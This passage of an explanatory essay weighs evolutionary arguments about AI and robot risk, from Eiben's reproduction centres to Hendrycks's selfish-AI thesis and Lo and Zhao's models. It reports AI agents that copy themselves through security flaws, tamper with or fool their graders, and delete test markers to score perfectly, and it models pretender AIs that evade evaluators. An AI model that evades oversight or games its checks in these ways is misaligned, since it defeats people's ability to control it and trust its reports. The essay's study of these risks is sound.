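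Müller and his co-authors also doubt the comparison with farm animals. Breeders have mostly changed traits such as fur color or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. AI developers select for intelligence, and people stay in control because they are more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess computers have long been far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak comparison, because a better chess program is better only at chess. Improvements to an agent that can write code and use the internet could also help it get around restrictions.

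Another of their objections is that breeding doesn't require a central breeder. When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of users can copy and alter it, and some will want it to evade filters or hold people's attention. Boudry points out that medieval farmers bred crops without a central program, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. If some of them breed harmful AIs, he says, human intentions are to blame, as with cigarettes. This may show that the process isn't blind, but it doesn't make the harm easier to prevent.

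Müller and his co-authors want AI reproduction to stay under centralized human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says this control must be "absolute and complete." The proposal is similar to Eiben's reproduction center, but such control is much harder to arrange for AI that anyone with a computer can copy. They want the control to be complete because partial control would select for AIs that can get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

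Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be very hard to eradicate. He expects them to resemble computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe. He also says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions one exception, the large Ice Age animals that humans drove to extinction, which he attributes to humans' unusual intelligence. He thinks feral AIs would differ from humans because they would have to compete with domesticated AIs, so his optimism depends a lot on the domesticated AIs staying loyal.

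### The July exchange

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism in July 2026, along with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that when experts disagree about a risk that might include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also argue, crediting Hendrycks, that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can only test what a complex AI does and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

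Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without permission. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. But it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario, because AIs that can copy themselves no longer need people to reproduce. This seems to be the strongest point in their reply, because Boudry and Friederich had defined domestication by human control of reproduction, and how long domestication will last therefore depends on whether AIs can reproduce without permission.

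In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds mainly to the other points. He says that planning for the worst has drawbacks, citing Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop whose prohibition left children blind from vitamin A deficiency. He adds that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a breeder's misjudgment produces one bad dog, while a company may already have released millions of copies of an AI it misjudged.

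He then argues that language models don't really deceive anyone. A moth's false eyespots help its genes spread, he says, but a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on whether its deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he wrote that deception lowers an AI's fitness because companies retrain models that they catch deceiving. If so, propagation does depend on whether the deception succeeds, since a model that isn't caught avoids that retraining.

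Boudry and his critics disagree less in practice than these arguments suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. The two sides differ mainly about how soon such agents could exist and how much harm they could do.

AIs that design their successors would complicate the distinction between breeding and blind selection. Boudry and Friederich expect such AIs to plan their own evolution with foresight, so it would not be blind even if people did not guide it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, treats directed design as a form of evolution in which an AI's success in designing and propagating descendants shapes the traits of later AIs. Foresight would make this process less random but would not ensure that the AIs' plans were good for people.

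In practice, somebody has to decide when a system has moved from one scenario toward the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter also published in PNAS, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
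- Rewards, market success or the ability to evade controls affect which versions survive.
- The system can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud accounts, robots or similar means.

Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry and could not release agents that rent their own computing power or deploy themselves unsupervised. The middle three properties are Lewontin's conditions in a form an auditor could check. But Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much, and many ordinary AI agents already have several of them.

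### An experiment with twenty calculators

Nearly all of this dispute is theoretical. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set out to provide some evidence in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They list several earlier warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution, including Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous." As the title indicates, someone can reject Hendrycks's emphasis on selfishness and still share his concern.

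The experiment used populations of 20 AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of one used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

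In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) they produced. A third group had no money, and the researchers replaced two of its agents at random each round to see what rewriting the prompts would do without selection. They ran each version ten times.

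| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Where tokens cost money, the agents stopped showing their work and got almost everything wrong. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator," and another included "Silence is mandatory." In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. The average agent was still losing money, though more slowly than its predecessors had, because 160 tokens cost more than the 100 units an answer earned.

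The agents could not have planned this, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them or the model that rewrote the prompts about the payments, and gave them no feedback. No one rewarded wrong answers either. Accuracy fell because this model uses tokens to work through a problem, so selecting against token use also selected against correct answers.

Accuracy in the group without selection rose to 67%, which suggests that rewriting alone may make prompts more thorough, although the change was not statistically significant with ten runs. The collapse in the token market went in the opposite direction, so selection is a convincing explanation for it. Fines also produced significantly higher accuracy than no selection, but the difference in token use between those two groups could easily have been due to chance.

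Pilgrim and colleagues say the cheap, useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs. By his definition they do, since their prompts spread at the expense of anyone who needed the right answer. But the agents did not seek power or resist removal. This was a breeder scenario, because the researchers set every payment and controlled all the copying. It supports the claim that breeders can get a harmful trait they never selected for, even in a population of only twenty calculator agents, but it does not show that AIs are about to go feral.

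Real markets differ in ways that could matter a great deal. The agents did not trade or communicate, they all used the same model, and nobody refused to pay for a wrong answer. Most businesses would soon drop a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues concede this for work that customers check, but point out that in some fields customers can't or don't check the answers.

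## Where the two arguments agree and part, and what physical robots add

Eiben and Hendrycks share many worries, but Eiben's remedy depends on robots being hard to make, while Hendrycks's argument depends on AI being easy to copy. Neither appears to have answered the other in print, and none of the 87 works Hendrycks cites is by Eiben, so there is no sign that one influenced the other.

### Shared worries

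Selection can produce harmful behavior in something that means no harm. Hendrycks illustrates this with animals. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother will then mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. The tire-cutting robots that Eiben and colleagues imagine also mean no harm. If this is right, checking machines for hostile intentions would miss much of the danger.

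Both men also expect selection to weaken safeguards. Eiben's robots might stop sharing their data. In Hendrycks's example, an AI that must report truthfully whether it is working for the good of humans could still get a dangerous plan past its overseers if it sincerely believed the plan was safe. He expects selection to favor this kind of self-deception, as the biologist Robert Trivers thinks it did in people. Eiben's mandatory data recorder would help a little because it logs a robot's actions rather than its beliefs, but somebody would still have to recognize the danger in the log.

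Eiben and colleagues would screen every newborn robot to catch values that have drifted. Hendrycks worries more about changes after release. An AI might pass its tests with only slight selfish tendencies, then learn that selfishness benefits it once it has more power. In his most extreme scenario, AIs can rewrite their own values, and those that care about anything besides spreading lose out to those that don't. This scenario is speculative, but the milder one would also apply to robots that keep learning as adults, so one inspection at birth would not be enough for them.

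Eiben's big-eyed robots are much like AIs that say "ouch!", plead "please don't turn me off!" or imitate a dead relative. Hendrycks thinks some people would protect such AIs whether or not the AIs felt anything. He wants developers to avoid building AIs that can suffer, so that the question of AI rights doesn't arise. Eiben would find this advice hard to follow, because engineers who evolve robots don't choose the robots' capacities.

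Losing control might not be unpleasant. Eiben's benevolent robots would run people's lives the way parents run their children's. Hendrycks makes a similar point with the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after people who live in comfort but are too weak to walk. Hendrycks fears that people who rely on AI for more and more tasks will become unable to manage without it, even if the AIs only do as they're told.

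For these reasons, neither man thinks making one machine safe is enough. Eiben and colleagues want to assess where a whole population may be heading, and Hendrycks compares AIs to fishers who each gain by catching more, even though none of them wants the fish to run out.

### Where they part

| | Eiben and colleagues | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Robot bodies and their control programs | AI systems of any kind |
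| What counts as reproduction | Building a robot from a new genotype | Copying, adapting, imitating or designing a successor |
| Who or what selects | Engineers' performance measures, or the environment | Companies, armies and users under competition |
| Intelligence the danger needs | An animal's may be enough | Eventually more than a human's |
| Main harm | Too many robots, harmful side effects, lost autonomy | Selfish AIs displace people from control |
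| Main remedy | One or a few reproduction centers | Safety research, regulation and less competition |

Much of the disagreement follows from the second row. A robot's offspring is a machine that somebody built, so people can count robots. If a rival's imitation of a successful AI also continues that AI's line, it is much less clear what to count, because one model might run as a million copies and one good idea might appear in five companies' products.

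The two men also see different problems with selection. Eiben and colleagues worry that a measure of performance will leave something out, such as other people's tires. Hendrycks worries about people who know what they are leaving out but think they have to. In his example, military leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they don't. A better measure of performance would help Eiben's engineers but do little for these leaders.

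The table simplifies Hendrycks's position on intelligence. He allows that an AI can be selfish toward people without knowing what a human is, but the catastrophe he describes depends on AIs that outperform people. He compares people's position to that of gorillas, which are stronger than humans but now depend on them for survival. He also argues that computer hardware is at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person takes. Intelligence matters little to Eiben's case, which depends more on whether robots can make their own parts.

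Their comparisons with nature also point to different harms. Eiben compares robots to locusts, which do damage through their numbers, while Hendrycks calls AIs an "invasive species" that could displace people. Limiting numbers is a good defense against locusts but a poor one against AIs that take over a growing share of a fixed amount of computing power.

### Could data centers serve as reproduction centers?

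Eiben's remedy works only if there are just a few places where people can make robots. Large data centers might be a partial equivalent for software, but this is an inference, since neither man discusses it.

Training the most capable AI models and running millions of copies both take many specialized chips. A government could in principle require tests before a model leaves the data center where its developer trained it, or limit how many copies run. This control would be stronger than Eiben's in one respect, because switching off a data center stops the AIs in it, while closing a robot factory leaves every existing robot running.

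However, a trained model is a file, so once someone publishes or steals it, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and small models need only an ordinary computer. Adapting a model also takes far less computing than training one. The imitation that Hendrycks counts as retention may not involve copying a model, since developers can learn an idea from a research paper or from an engineer who changes jobs.

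Another problem is that the companies that would have to enforce the limits are often the ones Hendrycks expects to neglect safety under competition. His argument applies to robots too. Eiben and colleagues allow for "a single or a few centers" without discussing who would run them. If rival companies ran several centers and sold the robots, the company with the quickest safety tests could deliver first, and the others would be tempted to shorten theirs. Having few centers would not be enough unless somebody outside the competition controlled them.

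A recent mathematical model suggests how AIs' dependence on people can make helping people worthwhile. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study populations of humans and AIs that affect each other's growth. AIs of one lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all. Each AI either spends some of its resources on helping people or puts them all into replicating itself. Helping leaves less for replication, but it can improve an AI's chances of recovering from a failure if people favor helpful AIs when they restore systems.

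If people offer restoration and no other reward, the share of helpful behavior that selection favors is

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping. People restore a helpful AI with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The AIs' own capacity to recover is a, and the capacity people provide is h. The formula applies when s is above one half, and a negative result means selection favors no help at all.

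Suppose that p is 2%, c is 10%, people always pick the right AIs and the AIs cannot recover alone. The share is then 0.02/0.10, or 20%. If people pick the right AIs only 90% of the time, the share falls to about 8%, and if they do so less than about 85.5% of the time, it is zero. Even if people always pick the right AIs, the share falls to zero once the AIs' own capacity reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

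So dependence on people does not by itself make AIs helpful, but it limits the damage they can do. In the model, AIs that cannot recover from failures without people cannot drive the human population to zero, because they lose their means of recovery as the population falls. AIs that can recover alone and grow fast enough may drive it to zero. Lo and Zhao ran one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. People gained the upper hand within ten human generations in 52% of the runs.

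Stricter control can also backfire. In another of their examples, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping control by 20%, and evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. Really helpful AIs win out only if AIs judged unhelpful lose between about 12% and 56% of their offspring. Openly selfish AIs do better if the penalty is smaller, and pretenders do better if it is larger, because evaluators sometimes punish honest AIs by mistake but never catch the pretenders. The same could happen at a robot reproduction center whose tests were harsh and easy to cheat.

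Lo and Zhao point to signs of such behavior in practice. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This is evidence that AIs can get around controls, but not that they acquired this ability through selection between lineages. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and assume from the start that self-directed AIs harm people.

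### What a body changes

A robot with a cutting tool can injure someone without understanding what a person is. Software usually has to do so through something else, such as a machine it controls or a person it persuades. Robots also compete with people for physical resources, which Eiben and colleagues say include even air and water. AI software needs electricity and chips, but it can copy itself without taking materials from things people use, such as houses.

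On the other hand, bodies slow evolution down. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 an hour, an AI could make 12,000 changes in the 12 hours that Eiben allowed for manufacturing one robot. Few of these changes would amount to a generation in the evolutionary sense, since selecting good changes over bad ones takes time. But people would have much more time to notice a problem with the robots than with the AIs.

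Because robots must be manufactured, engineers can also reject a dangerous genotype before anyone builds the robot. A stolen genotype is of little use without a factory, whereas a stolen AI model is nearly the finished product. But inspection probably works better for bodies than for behavior. An engineer may be able to tell from a genotype that a robot will have a blade, but not how its neural network will use it, especially after the robot has learned for a while.

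The manufacturing bottleneck slows only the evolution of bodies, since an existing robot can try out new control programs quickly. If a company sold a million identical robots and could update them remotely, their behavior could evolve at nearly the speed of software even if no new robots were built. Such robots would combine Hendrycks's fast copying with Eiben's physical dangers. A reproduction center that inspected only new robots would not detect the change, so the control programs would need a center of their own.

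### What evolved robots suggest about selfishness

Robot experiments have also provided evidence, most of it fairly old, on Hendrycks's premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. In 2011, Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller published a test of Hamilton's rule, the formula for when selection favors helping relatives.

Winfield (2024) describes this line of work in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. Small robots called Alice earned fitness by finding tokens and pushing them to a nest. One robot could move a small token alone, but moving a large one took several robots. In one study, a population of 1,000 robots in teams of ten evolved for 300 generations.

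When the arena held both kinds of token, teams of unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones, which was the best way for each robot to raise its own fitness. Related robots evolved to cooperate on the large tokens at a cost to themselves. Winfield says the work confirmed Hamilton's rule quantitatively. He lists the experiment as using ten physical robots, but 300 generations of 100 teams would require at least 30,000 trials, so most of the evolution presumably took place in simulation.

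This supports Hendrycks's claim that kin selection would not lead AIs to make sacrifices for humans, to whom they are not related. But when the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them, since none could succeed alone. This kind of cooperation doesn't require altruism, and it might extend to people for as long as AIs need them.

Lo and Zhao add another way around the lack of kinship. If people also reward AIs in normal times, their model favors complete helpfulness once

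(2s − 1) × reward ≥ cost of helping

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but people's accuracy in telling helpful AIs from unhelpful ones replaces relatedness. People can therefore benefit from selection without being an AI's relatives, but only if they judge its behavior well and have something to offer.

A 2009 study in PNAS by Sara Mitri, Floreano and Keller is closer to the worry about hidden information. Their robots evolved in simulation, where they looked for food and could emit blue light visible to the others. At first they emitted it at random, but because successful robots gathered around the food, the light was brightest there and led competitors to it. Selection then favored robots that emitted less light near food.

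No robot had to intend to deceive another, which fits both Eiben's concern about robots that stop sharing data and Hendrycks's view of deception. However, the robots never completely stopped giving away information. As the light became a less reliable clue, they gained less by hiding it. They were hiding food from competitors, and an inspector who removes suspicious robots might create stronger pressure to hide information.

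### When variation is designed

The robots in these experiments varied at random, as Eiben's would, but AIs can increasingly design their own changes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly populations adjust to a new environment under three forms of evolution. In their main example, the best behavior changes from choosing a certain action 40% of the time to choosing it 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way.

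In the Darwinian case, all members pass on their behavior unchanged, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage outgrows the other. In the Lamarckian case, members of the other lineage also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and pass on what they learned. In the agent-directed case, those members first produce modified versions of themselves and keep the best one, then learn as before.

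Eliminating 99% of the initial loss in growth takes about 145 generations in the Darwinian case and 22 in the Lamarckian one. Agent-directed evolution takes 6.2 generations if the AI tries one modification each time, and 3.9 if it tries ten. These figures don't directly compare random with designed variation, because the Darwinian population has no mutation. The model also assumes that every modification is an improvement, which gives the designers a considerable advantage.

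An evaluator with the wrong goal is more worrying. The AI improves just as quickly by the evaluator's measure, and trying more modifications only gets it to the wrong behavior sooner. Lo and Zhao cite a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-rewriting coding agents. One agent was supposed to stop claiming to have used tools it had not used, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on to detect such claims.

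In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population because the lineage with the right behavior still grows faster, but this can take a very long time. If the evaluator aims for 55% instead of 60%, the better lineage gains only about half a percent per generation on the other, by Lo and Zhao's formula. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

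In this model, natural selection fixes the evaluator's careless mistake, but the "right" behavior is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, which could be bad for people. The same process would undo a restriction that the evaluator had imposed for safety, so the result is consistent with Hendrycks's view that natural selection is the danger.

Designed variation would make Eiben's robots safer in one way, because engineers would build fewer arbitrary machines with accidental dangers. But if the measure of performance ignored other people's property, the robots might discover car tires sooner. Engineers would also lose some of the control they still have in second-order engineering, where they decide how genotypes mutate and mix. Eiben has long worked on such settings, and Lo and Zhao cite a 1999 paper he co-wrote about adjusting them. In Lo and Zhao's agent-directed case, the AI decides how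 many modifications to try, and an AI that optimized only for speed would try as many as its resources allowed.
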